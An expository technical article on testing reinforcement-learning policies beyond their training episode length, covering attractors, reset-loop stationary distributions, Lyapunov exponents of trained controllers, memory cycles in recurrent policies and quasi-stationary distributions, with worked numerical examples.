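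A distant goal gives little information about what to do next. Suppose a robot has to put three cubes in their places, and the recordings contain every order equally often. A goal state in which one cube has just left the table identifies the right first action among three, which is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits of information. The finished arrangement fits every first action, so as a goal it provides none. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about the recordings, the information a goal carries about the current action never increases with distance. It decreases when different routes lead to the same state.

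A network trained on many such goals learns to rely more on the current state and less on the goal, even when the goal is nearby. Zhou and colleagues measured how strongly the policy's action responded to small changes in each input, and found that the goal's share of the response fell at every distance. To counter this, they trained a separate policy only on nearby goals and pushed the main policy to respond to the state as that one does. This raised the success rate with three cubes from 4 to 30 percent, but the rate with four cubes still reached only 3 percent.

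Policies could keep most of their performance when the training data mixed a few distant goals with many near ones, so distance alone did not cause the drop in performance. Goals unrelated to the recorded action hurt every algorithm.

### How to test a policy past its training length

A sound test turns off the time limit and runs the policy for several times the training length. Vasan and colleagues ran their robot arms for five times the length of the fixed training episodes, the monster test was eight times as long as the shortest training episodes, and Hopper's run was 5,000 times as long. No single multiple is right for every task. In the drift example, a deviation that grows by 0.001 per step reaches a tolerance of 1 only at step 1,000, so a 500-step test would miss it, even though that is ten times the 50-step training length.

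Some runs never end, so the tester still needs a way to stop them. A rule like the one in the Atari experiments, which ends a run after a long time without reward, is reasonable in games but would also stop a robot that is correctly resting at its goal, if the reward there is zero. A large cap on the total number of steps avoids that mistake, as long as the tester reports the cap and the number of runs that reached it.

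The results should show behavior over time as well as the total score. Suppose one policy earns 0.5 at every step, and another earns 1 at every step until step 500 and nothing afterwards. After 1,000 steps, both have a total of 500. After 10,000 steps, the first has 5,000 and the second still has 500. Reporting the average reward in each block of steps shows the difference, and so does the share of runs that are still going at each point. Discounting would hide it, because with γ = 0.99 the second policy would look almost twice as good as the first, however long the run.

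A policy trained at the longer length is a useful comparison, but it can have the same fault, as the bricklayers show. When the task is small enough to calculate the optimum, the optimum is a better standard.

If the behavior does change, the tester can look for the reason by altering one thing at a time:

- Start a new run in a state that the long run reached late. If the policy fails there immediately, it probably cannot handle that state, however it got there.
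- Correct a quantity that has drifted, such as the robot's heading, and let the run continue. If the behavior recovers, accumulated error was the cause.
- Set the clock input back to a value from training and leave everything else as it is.
- Restore the conditions of the early steps, or remove them from the start. In the monster game, an agent that collects shields in a run that begins without monsters is not responding to the passage of time.

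## Does the notion of an attractor apply to a policy trained in episodes?

Researchers often use the word "attractor" for the states where a closed loop settles during a long test run. If the policy was trained in episodes, someone has to decide before the run what follows the last state of an episode. That decision can determine whether the loop has an attractor and which states belong to it.

### Two definitions

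Flint's 2020 essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, despite disturbances along the way. The system includes everything involved, for example both a robot and the vase it is moving, just as a closed loop includes both the policy and its environment.

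One of Flint's examples is a program that computes √2. It starts from an estimate of 1 and repeatedly takes a small step downhill on the function (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the estimate during the run, the program corrects it and still arrives at √2. The essay takes the basin to be every number the computer can represent, but the basin is smaller than that. With the step size in the essay's code, each step replaces x with

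x (1.008 − 0.004 x²)

The estimate converges to √2 from starts between 0 and 15.8, and to −√2 from a start at −1. It stays at 0 if it starts there, and it grows without limit if it starts above 22.5.

The mathematical definition of an attractor does not mention targets. Let F be the rule that turns each state into the next. A set of states A is an attractor if it meets three conditions:

- A run that starts in A stays in A.
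- Every run that starts close enough to A gets closer and closer to it.
- No smaller closed set inside A meets the first two conditions.

The basin of A is the set of starting points from which runs approach A. In the √2 program, √2 and −√2 are attractors, but 0 is not, because runs that start near it move away.

Flint also requires the target set to be small compared with the basin. This excludes a bottle cap, which keeps water molecules in the bottle but does not bring back any that are outside, so its target set is the whole basin. It also excludes the universe, or makes it an extremely weak case, because almost all possible configurations are already close to the disorder it is moving toward. The mathematical definition has no such condition, so an attractor may fill its entire basin.

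The size condition is hard to apply because it depends on how one describes the system. Suppose a robot always comes to rest within half a metre of a mark on the floor. The target circle takes up 0.8 percent of the floor in a 10 by 10 metre room and 79 percent in a 1 by 1 metre room, although the robot does the same thing in both. If the description includes the robot's speed and the target set contains only states at rest, the target set has zero volume in both rooms. The essay gives no threshold and treats optimization as a matter of degree.

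Flint's condition about disturbances adds little if a disturbance only changes the state, since a push within the basin gives the system another starting point there. It matters more when a disturbance changes something the state leaves out. A ball rolling down a valley stops at a barrier, but a capable robot whose task is to get it to the bottom could lift it over. The robot also makes the system more fragile, because a small change to its program could disable it or make it carry the ball uphill.

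Both definitions distinguish settling from repetition. A satellite repeats its orbit, but after a push it follows a new orbit and does not return to the old one. The essay therefore says a satellite is not an optimizing system, but later gives one as an example of a limit cycle, a closed path that nearby runs approach. Only the first classification fits the definitions. The point mass that swings 8 units to either side of its goal behaves similarly. If someone moves it out to 9 units at a turning point, it swings 9 units to either side from then on, so the goal isn't an attractor even though the mass keeps passing through it.

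The answer can also depend on which variables count as part of the state. The hopping robot that ran for a million steps moved further and further from its start, so no bounded set of its full states, which include position, can be an attractor. Its posture and speed nearly repeat with every hop, so they may still have an attractor.

### If the final state is frozen

When a run stops at the end of an episode, every ending is an attractor by definition. Under the usual convention, a fall and an arrival at the goal both lead to the same absorbing state, so the attractor is the same whether the policy succeeds or fails. The two endings can also be separate absorbing states, such as the exit and the crash in the Queue of Cars. A better policy then changes how often each one occurs, which the success rate already measures.

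Under this convention, even an agent that ignores its goal can qualify as part of an optimizing system. Suppose an agent starts at the closed end of a corridor, 10 cells from the goal, and picks each step at random. The run freezes when it reaches the goal. The agent takes 100 steps on average, compared with 10 for the direct route, but it is certain to arrive from any cell, and a push only changes how long this takes. The target set is one cell out of 11. If the run continues instead and the corridor is also closed at the goal end, the agent spends only 5 percent of its time in the goal cell.

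The term "attractor" is even less informative when episodes end at a time limit. A run that freezes at step 1,000 stays in whatever state it has reached, so any state can be a resting place. A push shortly before the limit changes where the run freezes. Flint's billiard balls are similar, since they always come to rest, but in a different arrangement if someone moves one.

### If the episode restarts

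In a reset loop, the agent keeps moving between states, so the natural object to study is the share of time it spends in each one. *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that every policy in such a loop has exactly one stationary distribution, under two conditions. Every terminal state must lead to the same distribution over next states, whatever action the agent takes there, and episodes must have a finite average length under every policy. A time limit guarantees the second condition.

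The proof first shows that the loop can get from any state it visits to any other. From the first state, the episode eventually ends, and the next episode has some chance of reaching the second state. It then shows that the average time until the loop returns to a given state is finite. A standard theorem about Markov chains says that a chain with these two properties has a unique stationary distribution, in which the probability of state s is

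ρ(s) = 1 / (average number of steps between visits to s)

Suppose every episode starts in the same state, takes exactly 10 steps and ends at the goal. The agent reaches the goal once every 10 steps, so the stationary distribution gives the goal a probability of one tenth. But the agent is at the goal with probability 1 exactly 100 steps after the loop starts, and with probability 0 one step later. The distribution of the agent's position keeps cycling and never converges to the stationary one.

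Now suppose each episode lasts 10 or 11 steps with equal probability. The loop now converges, because 10 and 11 have no common divisor above 1. The average episode lasts 10.5 steps, so the stationary probability of the goal is 9.5 percent. Convergence is slow because episode lengths differ by only one step. At step 105, the agent is at the goal with probability 25 percent, the chance that exactly 5 of the first 10 episodes were long. At step 100, the probability is only 0.1 percent, because all 10 episodes would have to be short. From around step 1,050 onward, the probability stays between 9.3 and 9.7 percent.

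The paper found similar differences in simulated robots. Hopper's state distribution converged after about 2 average episode lengths and Humanoid's after about 24. HalfCheetah's kept fluctuating, probably because all its episodes end at the same time limit. The paper proposes inserting a waiting state of random duration before each episode. With an average wait of roughly one episode length, Humanoid and HalfCheetah converged within 3 average episode lengths.

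The theorem covers every policy, including untrained ones, so a stationary distribution is no evidence that a policy has learned to settle anywhere. Neither is an attractor in such a loop. In the 10-step example, the ten states form a closed path, and the loop returns to it after any push because the episode eventually ends and the next one starts in the usual place. With a time limit, the same would happen with a robot that does nothing, because the restart removes the effect of the push whether or not the policy could have corrected it.

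The share of time spent in each state depends on the policy. If half of the 10-step episodes end at the goal and half elsewhere, the goal's share is 5 percent. In general, the goal's share is the success rate divided by the average episode length. But the share is the same for two robots that both reach the goal at step 10, even if one would have stopped there and the other would have driven on had the episode continued.

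Some reset loops never restart. The paper gives the example of a pole-balancing task without a time limit, where the best policy may keep the pole up forever. The loop is then one continued run, so the condition on episode length fails and the theorem does not apply.

### Discounting as a random restart

Discounting can be read as a chance that the run ends after each step. If the run restarts instead of ending, the result is a reset loop whose stationary distribution has a simple form. Let p_k(s) be the probability that the agent is in state s exactly k steps after a start, with no restarts in between. The loop restarts with probability 1 − γ at each step, so once it has run for a long time, the chance that its last restart was exactly k steps ago is (1 − γ)γ^k. The stationary probability of s is therefore

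d(s) = (1 − γ) [p_0(s) + γ p_1(s) + γ² p_2(s) + …]

Researchers call this the discounted visitation distribution, and many training algorithms use it to weight states.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs*, use the identity to analyse agents that see only part of the state and choose actions from a short window of recent observations and actions. They prove that after k steps from any start, the probability of any event differs from its value under the loop's stationary distribution by at most γ^k. Other analyses commonly assume a convergence rate of this kind, but here the restarts guarantee it. If two copies of the loop start in different states and restart at the same moments, they can follow the same path from the first restart on, and the chance of no restart in k steps is γ^k. With γ = 0.99,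 the difference is below 1 percent after 459 steps.

This stationary distribution can be very different from the long-run behavior of the same policy without restarts. Suppose a robot reaches its goal at step 40 and stays there. Without restarts, the share of time it spends at the goal approaches 100 percent. With restarts, the share is 0.99^40, or 67 percent, when γ = 0.99, and 1.5 percent when γ = 0.9.

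The distinction matters because the discounted return multiplied by 1 − γ equals the average reward per step in this loop. Training with a discount factor therefore favours policies that do well with restarts, which may not settle at the goal without them. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for each step at the goal. One policy arrives at step 40 and stays. Another arrives at step 35, leaves after 10 steps and never returns. In the loop with γ = 0.9, the first policy spends 1.48 percent of its steps at the goal and the second 1.63 percent. Training should favour the second policy, although it does not settle at the goal in a continued run.

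### If the run continues

In a continued run, the attractor can depend on what the policy does. In the example with two resting places, changing the discount factor changed the best policy and the number of attractors, although the environment was the same. But an attractor is well defined only once someone specifies several things that the training task may leave open.

The most obvious thing to specify is what happens after the episode ends. For a real robot, physics determines this, and a simulator usually has a setting for it, as Point Maze does. In chess, the rules allow no moves after checkmate, so a run can't continue unless someone invents new rules.

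For a time-aware policy, the clock is part of the state, so the full state never repeats while the clock keeps counting. Where the rest of the state settles depends on how the clock behaves. In the Last Moment problem, the best time-aware agent ends up in the trap if its clock runs out, but never enters it if the clock stays at two or more remaining steps.

If the policy has memory, that memory is also part of the state. If noise in the policy's actions can occasionally push the robot out of any bounded region, a stationary distribution describes its long-run behavior better than a set of states does.

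The choice of variables matters for conversations too. The text of a conversation between two copies of a language model only gets longer, so what Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" attractor state can be an attractor only in a summary of the conversation, such as its topic and tone.

### Do nearby runs converge?

To find out whether a closed loop returns after a push, one can start two runs very close together and measure the distance between them. If the distance changes from δ_0 to δ_t over t steps, the average rate of growth per step is

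λ = (1/t) ln(δ_t / δ_0)

For very small initial distances and very long runs, this rate is called a Lyapunov exponent. A system has as many exponents as state variables, one for each independent direction of the initial push. Nearby runs converge if the largest exponent is negative and separate exponentially if it is positive, which is characteristic of chaos. The sum of all the exponents is the rate at which a small volume of starting states grows or shrinks.

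Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated the exponents for trained policies on seven simulated control tasks without randomness. They trained three seeds each of SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, which learns a model of its environment and trains the policy on predicted runs. For each policy, they started from 20 initial states, pushed each state variable by 0.0001 and followed the system for 1,000 steps, rescaling the separations every 10 steps to keep them small. Their baseline, a controller that does nothing, had a largest exponent of 0.

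The three simplest tasks were moving a point mass to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up before balancing it. SAC and TD3 had negative exponents on all three, so nearby runs converged. Dreamer V3 had slightly positive exponents, and its policies kept moving within a region of high reward instead of settling into a single state. On the four harder tasks, in which a two-legged walker has to stand, walk or run and a "cheetah" has to run, the largest exponent was positive for all three algorithms. In one example, the researchers changed a walker's initial torso angle by 0.0005 degrees, and the runs had clearly separated after 50 steps.

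Young and Pugeault then tried to make Dreamer V3 less chaotic. During training, the algorithm's model predicted three possible futures from the same state, and the new method penalised the policy for differences between them. The table gives the largest exponent and the average total reward, out of a maximum of 1,000.

| Task | Exponent, ordinary | Exponent, with penalty | Reward, ordinary | Reward, with penalty |
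|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.033 | −0.028 | 870 | 881 |
| Balance pole | 0.025 | 0.023 | 979 | 971 |
| Swing up pole | 0.015 | 0.024 | 781 | 866 |
| Walker, stand | 0.169 | 0.065 | 973 | 962 |
| Walker, walk | 0.161 | 0.141 | 949 | 951 |
| Walker, run | 0.135 | 0.111 | 646 | 698 |
| Cheetah, run | 0.034 | 0.028 | 738 | 675 |

An exponent of 0.169 means the distance between two runs doubles about every 4 steps, and an exponent of 0.065 means it doubles about every 11. The penalty reduced the exponent on six of the seven tasks, but only the point mass became stable. The ordinary standing walker scored 973 out of 1,000 despite its large exponent, so a policy can do its task well even when its exact movements are unpredictable.

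On every task with a positive largest exponent, the sum of the exponents was negative. Young and Pugeault conclude that the runs separate but stay within a limited region, a chaotic attractor. The exponents alone do not prove this, because one also has to show that the runs stay bounded. For example, if one number doubles at every step and another shrinks to a tenth of its value, the exponents are 0.69 and −2.30. Their sum is negative, but the first number grows without limit. The horizontal position of a running robot does not stay bounded either, so the claim can hold only for the remaining variables.

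If a policy does not observe the robot's horizontal position, even a stable gait has a largest Lyapunov exponent of at least 0, because a robot that starts one centimetre further forward stays one centimetre ahead forever. Dreamer's values for the walker, between 0.135 and 0.169, are well above 0, so the evidence for chaos is still good. But it covers only 1,000 steps, the same length as the evaluation episodes, so it doesn't show whether longer runs are chaotic too.

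A chaotic system can have an attractor. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) illustrates this with the logistic map, which replaces a number s between 0 and 1 with m s (1 − s), for a constant m. With m = 4, the distance between two nearby runs doubles on average at every step, so an initial difference of one ten-billionth becomes large after about 33 steps. But for almost every start, the share of time spent in each part of the interval converges to the same values, so these shares can be predicted even when the individual numbers no longer can. A run spends about 20 percent of its time below 0.1, another 20 percent above 0.9, and 6 percent between 0.45 and 0.55.

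With m = 4, the run visits the entire interval between 0 and 1. Since the target set is as large as the basin, the map would not count as an optimizing system under Flint's definition. A chaotic walker might count, because a robot that stays upright uses only a small part of the postures its body can take.

### Cycles in a policy's memory

A policy with memory has an internal state that can settle even if the environment restarts. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for limit cycles in such policies. They trained three types of recurrent network, which update an internal memory at every step. The tasks were random 10-by-10 mazes, in which the agent sees only the 3-by-3 block of cells around it, and video games with randomly generated levels. They trained some policies with PPO and others with evolution strategies,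 which make random changes to the network and keep the ones that help.

In each trial, the agent played the same maze or level several times. The environment restarted after each episode, but the agent kept its memory, so it could use what it had learned earlier. After a few episodes, the agent's behavior stabilized, and its memory went through the same closed loop of states in every episode. When Li and colleagues disturbed the memory or the environment, the memory usually returned to the loop.

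They measured this with a finite-time Lyapunov indicator, the average rate at which two nearby runs separate over K steps. With K = 1,000, the indicator was mostly negative for trained policies and positive for random networks. Recovery was slower in the games Bossfight and Bigfish, where the agent has to react to moving enemies or fish and each episode goes differently.

Their explanation is that restarts give the agent nearly the same sequence of observations in each episode, and that the trained network tends to lose differences between its memory states. Suppose that, given the same observations, each step multiplies the distance between any two memory states by at most c, where c is below 1. An episode of T steps then multiplies it by at most c^T, which is about 0.005 for c = 0.9 and T = 50. Repeating the same episode therefore brings every memory state to a single repeating cycle.

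By this argument, any sufficiently forgetful network would develop a cycle if it received the same observations over and over, even if its actions made no sense. To check for this, Li and colleagues recorded the observations from one successful episode, replayed them to the network from 100,000 random memory states, and kept only the cycles in which the network chose the same actions as in the recorded episode. Most cycles failed this check. In a real run, their different actions would lead to different observations, which would break the cycle. Cycles that passed appeared only in trained networks.

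The cycles also contained useful information about the task. An agent whose memory was placed in the right cycle for a maze settled on the best route after about 50 steps, compared with about 250 for an agent that had to explore first. Li and colleagues needed to set only the part of the memory most closely related to the route, and could leave the rest random.

These are good reasons to say the memory has an attractor in a reset loop. But the regular observations that sustain it come from the restarts, so the results don't show what the same agent would do if it stayed at the goal. Li and colleagues suggest that recurrent policies without episodes might settle into fixed points or chaotic attractors, and say this remains to be tested.

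### Substitutes for finite runs

For systems that eventually stop working, Flint suggests saying that the system tends towards its target set until a time T. This fits policies trained in episodes well, as long as one states T. A humanoid robot that lunges at its target and then falls over meets the definition if T is the time of arrival, and fails it if T is a few seconds later. The exit probability in *Survival Reinforcement Learning* is a more detailed measure of the same kind.

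The finite-time Lyapunov indicator also applies to a run of limited length, but its value depends on K. Because the logarithms in the average add up, it depends only on the first and last distances:

(1/K) ln(δ_K / δ_0)

Suppose two runs start 0.0001 apart and separate at an exponential rate of 0.16 per step. After about 58 steps they are 1 apart. If the states can't get much further apart than that, the indicator over 1,000 steps is only 0.009. Rescaling the separation regularly, as Young and Pugeault did, helps prevent this. Computer rounding can cause the opposite problem when runs converge, because once they are identical they cannot get any closer.

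A policy can also have a negative indicator and still perform badly. If two walking robots fall over and come to rest in the same position, the distance between their states shrinks to zero. The indicator measures whether runs converge, so one still has to check which state they converge to.

A quasi-stationary distribution is useful when runs eventually fail but behave regularly before that. It describes where the agent is likely to be after a long time, given that no ending has occurred. Let q(s) be such a distribution over the states in which the run is still going. After one more step, some of the probability has gone to endings, and the rest must have the same shape as before:

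Σ_s q(s) P(s' | s) = α q(s')

Here α is the chance that the run survives the step. Starting from q, the time until the ending therefore averages 1/(1−α) steps.

Suppose a walking robot is either steady or stumbling. At each step, a steady robot starts to stumble with probability 0.02. A stumbling robot recovers with probability 0.6, keeps stumbling with probability 0.2 and falls with probability 0.2. A fallen robot never gets up. Solving the equation gives q = 97.5 percent steady and 2.5 percent stumbling, with α = 0.9951. Once the robot has been walking for a while, it falls after another 204 steps on average and has about a 0.7 percent chance of lasting another 1,000 steps.

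In this example, the only attractor of the continued run is the floor, and the same would be true for a robot that falls once a year. The quasi-stationary distribution describes the walking, and α measures how long it lasts. One can estimate both by simulating many robots at once and replacing each one that falls with a copy of a randomly chosen robot that is still upright. Restarting fallen robots from the initial position, as a reset loop does, would mix the start of each run into the result.

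With a finite number of states, the distribution of states among runs that haven't ended converges to a unique long-run form if the agent can get from any non-ended state to any other and its visits to states aren't periodic. This long-run distribution doesn't exist if every run ends by a fixed time limit, because no runs are left after that. If reaching the goal ends the run, the distribution covers only runs that haven't reached it, and may describe a robot stuck behind a wall.

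### Does the policy have an attractor?

The argument that a policy trained in episodes has no attractor is that the training task doesn't specify what the policy should do after the episode ends. Suppose two networks earn the same reward in every training episode, but if the run continues, one brakes at the goal and the other drives past. Saying that only the first has an attractor at the goal would describe how the networks happened to generalise, not anything the task required. Whether a policy has an attractor can also depend on the clock setting or the choice of what follows the last step, neither of which is part of the policy.

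The argument for using the continued run is that an attractor always belongs to a whole system. A ball has no attractor until someone specifies the valley, but the valley still has a lowest point. The two networks may differ by accident, but a person who leaves both robots switched on will see one stop at the mark and the other move away, whether or not training favoured the behavior.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different questions. The first is right about the training task considered alone, and right to reject any claim that training must have produced an attractor at the goal. The continued run is a better basis for claims about what a robot will do, but those claims must specify which environment the robot is in, what its clock does, whether its actions are random and which variables count. If nothing determines what follows the ending, as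 in chess, the question of whether there is an attractor has no answer.

Tests can support such a claim but cannot prove it. If someone pushes a robot away from its mark 100 times and it returns every time, then with 95 percent confidence it has at least a 97 percent chance of returning after another push of the same kind. The result does not cover stronger pushes or pushes made after the robot has stood there for a week.
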